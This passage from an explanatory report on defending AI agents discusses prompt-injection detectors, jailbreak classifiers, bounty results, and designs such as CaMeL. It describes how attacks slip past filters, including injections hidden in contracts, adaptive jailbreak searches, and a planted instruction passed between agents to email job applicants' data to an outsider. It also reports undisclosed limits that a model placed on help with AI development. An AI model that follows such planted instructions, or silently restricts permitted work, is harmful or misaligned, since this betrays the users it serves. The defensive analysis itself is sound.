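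Several detectors recognised an attack on its own but missed it inside a contract. The first version of Protect AI's detector flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when they were presented alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them among ordinary clauses. An attacker facing such a detector doesn't need clever wording, because the rest of the document hides the attack, much as harmless text hid malware from Cylance.

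Large models did far better. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts. In the cheapest good arrangement, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, screened everything and Opus checked whatever Haiku flagged. This caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms on the commercial contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. But this was also a static test with only nine attack templates, and nobody revised the attacks to deceive the judge.

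### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

The result for contracts suggests that, more generally, a fast detector could handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a judge. Lan and colleagues at eBay tested this on 47,611 items, using as the detector either PromptGuard 2 or Jev, a commercial model designed to give reliable probabilities. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send about 92% of items to the judge. At that setting, it also blocked more than 40% of harmless items, partly because the researchers had set the judge to be extremely cautious.

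Heimann and colleagues sent the passages that Haiku flagged to the larger model, which could remove false alarms but not recover attacks that Haiku had missed. Their method worked because Haiku missed few attacks. Lan and colleagues instead relied on their first stage, PromptGuard 2, to report low confidence when it might be wrong, but it did not. When the larger version missed an attack, it gave an average probability of 98.9% that the text was harmless.

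Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same with PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's second version. The study set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a simple test, then kept that threshold for other material, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' confidence in their mistakes was almost always at least 99%. They responded mainly to harmful subject matter, such as a scam, rather than to the presence of instructions in a document. So when an email contained a hidden instruction to translate or encode the answer, they treated the instruction as entirely safe. An AI model used as a judge had the same weakness.

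PromptGuard 2 caught about 1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate in Lan and colleagues' test, which was unusually hard for it. Most of the attacks came from BIPIA, where the detector had also done badly in the October study, and nearly all of the harmless items came from a benchmark that includes prompts chosen to resemble attacks. The GPT-5.5 judge was the best overall at ranking attacks above harmless items, but at the usual threshold it still missed 17% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless items. Because attacks made up 88% of the test, the share of alarms that were real can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary traffic.

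### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a series of competitions in attacking AI models, and co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. In his essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, last edited in February 2026, he argues that guardrails "don't work" and make companies overconfident. He took the argument to a wider audience in December 2025 on a podcast that Lenny's Newsletter published as *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*.

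Schulhoff objects first to how vendors sell guardrails. A vendor runs an automated attack tool on a customer's chatbot, and the tool always finds attacks that work, because every current model can be broken. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly stops 99% of attacks. That figure usually comes from tests on old attacks written for other targets, and Schulhoff suspects that the vendor's own attack tool would break its guardrail too.

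He adds that a model like GPT-5 can receive more possible prompts than a 1 followed by a million zeros, so a guardrail that stops 99% still lets an unimaginable number through. This is a weak argument. Almost all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would send, and the number of possible computer files is just as vast, yet antivirus products stop most of the malware in circulation. A guardrail's usefulness depends on which attacks people actually use and how easily they can find new ones.

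Schulhoff also thinks most companies don't need a guardrail. If a chatbot has no access to tools or private data, a user who tricks it gains little they couldn't get from a public model. He recommends restricting what agents can reach, running their code in isolation, and having someone on staff who understands AI attacks. He sees some use for narrow filters, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors.

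Like the vendors he criticises, Schulhoff has a commercial interest. His businesses sell courses on attacking AI systems, a certification exam, attack tests and security advice, and he advertises all of them in the essay. His advice to hire or train an expert favours these businesses. But he also tells most readers that prompt injection is not a problem for them, and that testing a model by itself is pointless for anyone except its developer, which is unlikely to help him sell tests.

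One reply is that many attackers are opportunists who give up easily. Schulhoff counters that people in his competitions kept going when they met a guardrail. But they had come to break it and could win prizes, so their persistence is weak evidence of how someone who sends the same injection to thousands of agents would behave.

The stock attack in Nasr and colleagues' tests better indicates how detectors perform against opportunists. PIGuard stopped it completely and Protect AI's detector halved its success rate, but both made the system much worse at ordinary tasks. PromptGuard cut the success rate only from 30% to 26%, and Model Armor to 28%. A buyer therefore has to check whether a guardrail stops even lazy attackers. The stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector.

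That last result supports an argument in *Betting Against the Models*, a commentary that predicts outside filters will lose their value as AI models get better at resisting attacks. If the model already ignores most crude injections, the filter stops few additional attacks but still raises false alarms. Current filters are worst at catching the stronger attacks that remain. However, GPT-5 Mini still failed in 75% of scenarios when the search adapted its attacks, so a better filter could still stop many attacks that a resistant model does not.

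Supporters of guardrails also say that no single defence has to be perfect if there are several layers. Garraghan compares a guardrail to a web application firewall, calling it "a piece of the puzzle" that nobody should rely on alone. Munirathinam offers a little evidence for layering. An attack aimed at one of prompt-shield's detectors cut that detector's catch rate from 100% to zero, but the full set still caught all 20 altered texts. However, the attacker had not tried to evade the other detectors. When Nasr and colleagues attacked combinations of detectors directly, they evaded them, as criminals evaded antivirus products when they tested malware against all of them at once.

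Layers of defense help more when they fail for different reasons. A rule that an agent may not email strangers works however innocently an injection is worded. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends using detectors as filters, combined with limits built into the system.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) argues for fixing new bypasses as soon as they appear, rather than putting great effort into building the best possible detector at one moment. Antivirus companies worked this way for decades. Frequent updates protect customers who encounter an attack after the vendor has seen it, but the vendor may never see an injection written for one company's agent.

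A detector's records can also make it worth having. An attacker who needs 20 to 50 attempts will probably set off some alarms, and a company that watches for them can suspend the account before an attempt succeeds. Prompt-shield similarly becomes stricter with a source that keeps sending borderline texts. Schulhoff himself considers observability, the recording and study of what an AI system does, very useful.

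This works best on users who attack a chatbot directly. Someone planting an injection can test it on a private copy of the agent and send only the version that works. Biswas's results also mean that many successful attacks would leave no trace in the detector's log, because the detector scored them as almost certainly safe, not borderline.

Blue41's *2025 lessons learned from OWASP* recommends a second layer that monitors the agent for unusual behaviour, such as a request to a database it has never used. Blue41 sells this kind of monitoring. Such monitoring does not depend on how the attacker phrased the injection, much as behaviour monitoring in antivirus did not depend on how malware was packed. But agents also do unfamiliar things for legitimate reasons, so most alerts may be false when attacks are rare.

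## Jailbreak classifiers run by AI developers

The large AI developers run filters on their own models, mainly to stop users from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Unlike most companies that sell prompt-injection detectors, they control the models they protect. They also see all the traffic, can retrain their filters within weeks and need to guard only a few topics. Under these conditions, Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests improved markedly during 2025 without blocking harmless requests more often.

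### How Anthropic trained its first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is much less useful.

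The filters are named after their "constitution", a set of written rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions in every category, along with answers to them.
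2. Other programs translate and reword these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds a stock of ordinary questions and answers to limit false alarms.
4. It trains one classifier to read the user's input and another to read Claude's answer.

After each word or part of a word that Claude writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Because this happens as Claude writes, users don't have to wait for a check of the finished text. To prepare for a new danger, Anthropic can add it to the rules and generate examples before anyone has seen an attack.

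Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so this result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would resist jailbreaks.

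The improved version was practical. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% without them to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is a small enough increase to be chance. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

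These prompts were a static test, though some were designed to get past classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports an adaptive test. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

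Adaptive attackers also got past these classifiers, but they needed much more effort than Nasr and colleagues, whose search usually got past prompt-injection detectors within a few dozen attempts. The challenge also set a harder task, because one method had to work on all eight questions. In other ways it was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them and investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

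### A cheaper filter that reads the model's own workings

Testers found universal jailbreaks for the first classifiers and for two of the designs that followed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response and reports how much getting past the filter degrades the model's answers. One known attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

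Unlike the old system, the new one has a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Another difference is that a filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

The third change is that the lightweight filter is a linear probe. Like the simple filter used to explain the Cylance bypass, a probe adds up weighted evidence, but its evidence is the numbers Claude computes internally as it processes the conversation. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, and together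 they caught more attacks than either alone.

Red Hat objects that a filter has to run on a weaker model than the one it protects. The probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the stronger model's internal processing. An outside vendor can use a probe only if it has access to the model's internals.

In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A "serious bypass" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

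| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The gain in cost is the clearest, while the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few bypasses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four bypasses, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none if discoveries were independent. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Still, the first system did worst and the last did best, with similar refusal rates, so the improvement did not come from blocking more. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found no universal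 jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The comparison overstates the progress, because their rebuilt version of the first classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they used larger models or more training data. Both cost money, and the cheaper design leaves more to spend on them, which is another reason to expect further gains.

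OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a second system that uses more compute checks it for harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort and does not show how much harder an attack has become. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again.

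### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak for each of two models released six months apart. The later model took about 40 times as long, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Xander Davies of the institute gave the times as about ten minutes and over seven hours (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

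The comparison covers only requests for help with biological misuse. In another example from Davies, jailbreaking took five hours for biology but ten minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varied by provider, from about half an hour to five hours. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to companies' investment in protecting some topics. More capable models were generally not much more resistant, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

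Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on who is trying and what tools they use, and experts who have broken ten models may break the eleventh faster. It also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds unless the developer notices. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

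It is unclear whether the trend continued in 2026. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The better model in the 2025 comparison took seven hours to jailbreak, but that test covered a different subject, so the two times are not directly comparable.

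In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program searches for the jailbreaks, hours of expert work become a less useful measure of a system's defences, and the attacker's computing budget matters more. None of the posts the institute's red team listed between that announcement and late November was about how long it takes to jailbreak newer models.

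0DIN, a company that collects and tests jailbreaks, found 130 older jailbreaks that still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The testers lost access to Fable 5 before they had finished, so 11 is a minimum. The test was also static, and mainly shows that Anthropic's safeguards had become better at stopping known methods.

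### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic considered Fable 5 capable enough to seriously help hackers and people making biological weapons, so it set the classifiers to cover much more than before, including most questions about biology and chemistry. When the classifiers flag a request, a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also cover attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers.

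Switching to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive. A Fable 5 user whose innocent question about viruses is flagged still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic could therefore tolerate many more false alarms than if it refused every flagged request, and it deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin".

Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is far above the 0.05% of requests that the weapons filter flagged in December 2025, although a session can contain many requests. Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks came partly from flagging more requests, so that resistance is weaker evidence of better detection than the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues.

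According to Anthropic, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic denied the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the model's launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. The company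 nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic explains that helping someone discover the Log4Shell flaw would have scored highly in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Without a shared scale, two testers can count the same model's failures very differently. However, this scale comes from companies whose own models would be rated on it.

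In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced switches from Fable 5 to a weaker model on biology requests by about 85%. Part of the drop came from the change in policy, because Anthropic had chosen at launch to block almost everything on the subject. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught dangerous content but gave no detection rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for most professional biologists.

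Fable 5.2, released in November, still used the design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people who work in cybersecurity to expect frequent switches. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless.

### What a developer can do that an outside vendor cannot

A developer can close the accounts of persistent attackers. Testers of the latest weapons filter made about 114 attempts an hour on average, and the one serious bypass took 30 hours to find. At that pace, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in that time, which gives the developer plenty of time to close the account. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, but must create them and keep them from looking related. An outside vendor can report suspicious activity, but its customer usually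 has to decide whether to close the account.

A developer also learns from all its customers' traffic, as a large mailbox provider does. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. It says it will not train new Claude models on this data. Customers who handle confidential material may still object, and a third-party filter that runs on their own computers would not require them to share any data.

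The narrow scope helps as much as the access. A weapons filter can flag a whole area of chemistry, and most users will never notice because they never ask about it. A general-purpose guardrail has no comparable area that it can over-block without users noticing. However, the weapons filter protects only against requests in its own area, as the ten-minute jailbreaks for other content show.

The developer also loses more than a vendor does when its filter fails. Fable 5 was off the market for almost three weeks because of a single report of a bypass, while a vendor whose filter misses an attack may lose one customer or never hear about it. This gives Anthropic a reason to offer up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on biological threats and to publish results that show its filter failing. It also gives Anthropic a reason to play down other people's findings.

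A developer may also use its filter to protect its own business. Anthropic's Fable 5 initially limited its help with building advanced AI and did not tell users. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to show when this happened but kept the limits (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic may have had good safety reasons, but the limits also affect potential competitors, who cannot choose a different filter for the same model. Microsoft's control of Windows created a similar conflict for antivirus companies.

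Developers' classifiers don't protect models that anyone can download, because users can run those models without them. The institute's experts found such models about 15 times easier to jailbreak, according to Davies.

### Why prompt injection is harder

A classifier can often recognise a request about weapons from its subject, but a prompt injection can read like a routine office note. The rules for a weapons filter can list forbidden topics, whereas rules for prompt injection would have to describe who may tell the agent to do what, which differs for each user and task.

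In cybersecurity, a company's own security tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. This may help explain why cybersecurity was not among the areas with the company's lowest false-positive rates by September 2026. Those areas were biology, copying attempts and AI development.

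Attackers who plant prompt injections also need fewer successes than attackers who want help with a weapons project. Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of steps and assume, from their most successful tester's results, that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of them. If a project needs detailed answers for ten steps and the steps are independent, the attacker gets all ten only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). A thief who plants an injection may need an agent to make only one payment, and will know at once whether it worked.

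Two of the developer's best tools also become much less useful. Closing the account does not help when it belongs to the victim, and passing a suspicious email to a weaker model could make matters worse, because that model may be more likely to follow the email's instructions.

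## SQL injection's cure and the search for an equivalent in AI agents

A web application firewall tries to recognise SQL injection in each request. Programmers can instead make the attack impossible by writing the application so that the database never runs a visitor's text as a command. Researchers have been looking for a similar defence against prompt injection since at least 2023. Their designs can protect an agent even after an attacker has manipulated the model, but they restrict what the agent can do.

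### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author. A careless programmer builds each database command by joining pieces of text, so a search for Austen produces this:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` in the search box, the command becomes:

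```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", every book meets the condition and the site lists the whole catalogue. This is harmless for a library, but the same trick could make another site list its customers. An ordinary search for O'Brien also fails, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name.

In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

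```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it looks at the visitor's text, which it then treats only as a name to search for. If a visitor tries the same trick, the database looks for an author called "x' OR 'a'='a" and finds nobody. It can still find books by O'Brien, because it treats the apostrophe as part of the name. Because nothing has to recognise an attack, there are no false alarms and rewording the attack does not help.

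A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. An application that lets visitors choose which column to sort by therefore needs another safeguard, such as a fixed list of permitted columns.

### How far SQL injection has declined

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, according to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who writes that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". Other evidence supports a decline, though perhaps a less complete one. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024) found that public reports of SQL injection flaws fell sharply after 2009. But Dark Reading's *The Long Road to Secure Applications* (2013) reports that the earlier decline had stalled, and that the testing company Veracode still found such flaws in 32% of the web applications it examined between early 2011 and mid-2012. Parameterised queries, the cure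 for SQL injection, had been available for years by then but had not eliminated it.

Two rankings disagree about the trend in SQL injection. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from over 2.8 million applications, moved injection flaws down from third place to fifth and describes SQL injection as infrequent but severe. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* moved SQL injection up from third place to second and lists four cases that attackers have exploited. OWASP measured how many tested applications had each flaw, whereas MITRE works from published reports, which can cover obscure plug-ins as well as popular products. SQL injection is probably uncommon on well-maintained sites but still easy to find in neglected software.

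Firewalls do not explain the fall in the number of flaws, because they leave the flaws in the code. They may have prevented many break-ins, but these figures do not include break-ins.

The best evidence that safer defaults work comes from Google. In 2013 the company began redesigning the interfaces its programmers use to query its large databases. The old interfaces accepted any text as a command, but the new ones accept only a special type of text built in safe ways. Code that supplies ordinary text does not compile. In a 2024 overview of its security work, Google reports that it had seen no SQL injection flaws in the hundreds of applications built this way over the previous decade.

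*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains why Google did not rely on training its programmers. A function that inserts a search condition into a database command is safe only if everyone who uses it supplies trustworthy text, perhaps from distant parts of the program. Nobody can reliably check that in a large program. On a podcast from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the host said the industry had "thrown WAFs" at such flaws and asked Kern for the right way to fix them. Kern blamed interfaces that leave programmers responsible for using them safely.

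Google's record is self-reported, and few companies could copy its method exactly. Most of its large services share one code repository, where security experts must approve any exception. Smaller companies can get some of the same benefit from web frameworks that parameterise queries by default.

### Why the NCSC doubts that prompt injection has a cure

A database distinguishes commands from data, and a parameterised query keeps them separate. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's line in the same form.

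Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, or they can mark which text comes from outside. David C thinks these methods are worthwhile but only make an attack less likely to succeed. In December 2025 he concluded that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. He wrote that no product or appliance can remove the risk, and warned buyers to beware of any that claims to "stop" it.

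He suggests treating a language model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who deceives the model can use every tool it has, and should use ordinary software to limit those tools. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

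One objection is that models may learn to respect the boundary between instructions and data so reliably that it no longer matters that their design doesn't enforce it. Zenity Labs, which generally favours limits built into software, acknowledges this argument and notes that benchmark scores are improving. Results such as Anthropic's browser test, in which every attack failed, show that working attacks are becoming harder to find. They cannot rule out such attacks, though, whereas a parameterised query does so for the values it handles.

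Many websites relied on databases before most of their operators dealt with SQL injection, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and David C also warns that those that ignore prompt injection in the design may suffer a similar wave of breaches. The harm will depend on what companies let the models do.

### Taking privileges away from the model that reads

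David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email you but cannot open your files, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to open them either.

The rule is harder to follow when a task needs both. An assistant that answers strangers' questions about when you are free has to read their messages and your calendar. Its designer then has to split the work so that the part that reads the messages cannot decide what to do with the calendar.

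*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to divide or restrict an agent's work. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make a request that leads to the wrong action on the list |
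| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Change the content of an email the agent was going to send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Corrupt a value that the second model extracts |
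| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence which information the model looks up |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, one malicious file could contain instructions that make the model send other files to the attacker. Under the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker could still get the malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice.

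Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of application, including a booking assistant, a tool for screening CVs and a programming agent. They do not think general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns work because they are designed to prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system of this kind. It develops the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had suggested in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as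 follows:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, asks a second model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The second model reads the email. It has no tools, and it has to return something in the form of an email address. The planning model never sees the answer.
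4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow messages only to known contacts. If the address is unfamiliar, it asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all of the user's mail to a stranger. The planning model never reads the instruction, the program has no step for forwarding mail, and the second model has no tools for doing so. As with a parameterised query, the system fixes the command before the data arrives.

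The attacker can still try to make the second model return the wrong address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design and added the labels and policies to deal with it. A database does not have this problem, because it only compares the visitor's text with its records and does not use the text to decide where to send a message.

In his essay against guardrails, Schulhoff described CaMeL as a system that chooses an agent's permissions at the start, and argued that an attacker could still hijack an agent allowed to both read and send email. In February 2026 he added a note calling this a mischaracterisation and saying that such an attack does not work against the original CaMeL. Two of his other complaints do not depend on the mistake. He thinks that most engineering teams lack the time or talent to build detailed permissions, and that it can be hard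 to know in advance which ones a task will need.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo, the simulated office used to test detectors, so that one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialised agents. The table shows how many of 949 attacks succeeded against each model. "Multi-CaMeL" is their extended version of CaMeL.

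| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicants' database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated its contents as untrusted. But the agent in charge then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider.

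Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. The other carries data, which is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, protecting each agent separately is not enough, because some request will always let untrusted text influence the plan.

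CaMeL's protection also lowered the share of tasks completed, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a different benchmark with 112 industrial tasks and no attacks. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results, and cannot revise it when a result is unexpected.

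CaMeL might still protect a company using GPT-5.5, even though these results suggest that it would reduce the number of completed tasks without stopping any attacks. The test was static, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist stronger, adaptive attacks. CaMeL's result depends much less on how attacks are worded, because rewording an email does not let the planning model read it. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so the test did not measure the protection or inconvenience that policies add.

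*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when tested with policies, but completed far fewer tasks. Some injections succeeded when it was tested without policies. In one case, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

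A request to pay the bill in an attached file also leaves the decision to an untrusted document. The system can tell that the account number came from the file, but not whether it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems failed on the same few cases, and attributed this to a limit of data tracking rather than a fault in any one design. Phoning the supplier to check the number would help, as it does against invoice fraud by email.

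The loss of function may be avoidable. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a system called RANDORI, which completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

Other work in 2026 tries different ways to enforce the limits. CaMeL checks its policies when the program is about to call a tool, so it may stop a task halfway through. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the plan before it runs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) places the agent in a sealed compartment of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gives each tool its own channel. The kernel lets the agent call only the tools whose channels it holds. The researchers tested this by replacing the agent with a script that imitates an attacker in full control of the agent, a harsher assumption than a successful prompt injection.

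### Who has adopted such designs

In the summer of 2025, Zenity Labs described several simple limits that large companies had built into their AI products to guard against prompt injection. Salesforce's assistant displayed customer records without passing them to the model, so the model could not follow instructions planted in them. Microsoft's Copilot did not display certain images, because an attacker could use an image's web address to smuggle data out. ChatGPT displayed an image only if its address had come from the user. Zenity Labs expected that someone might eventually find a way round each of these limits.

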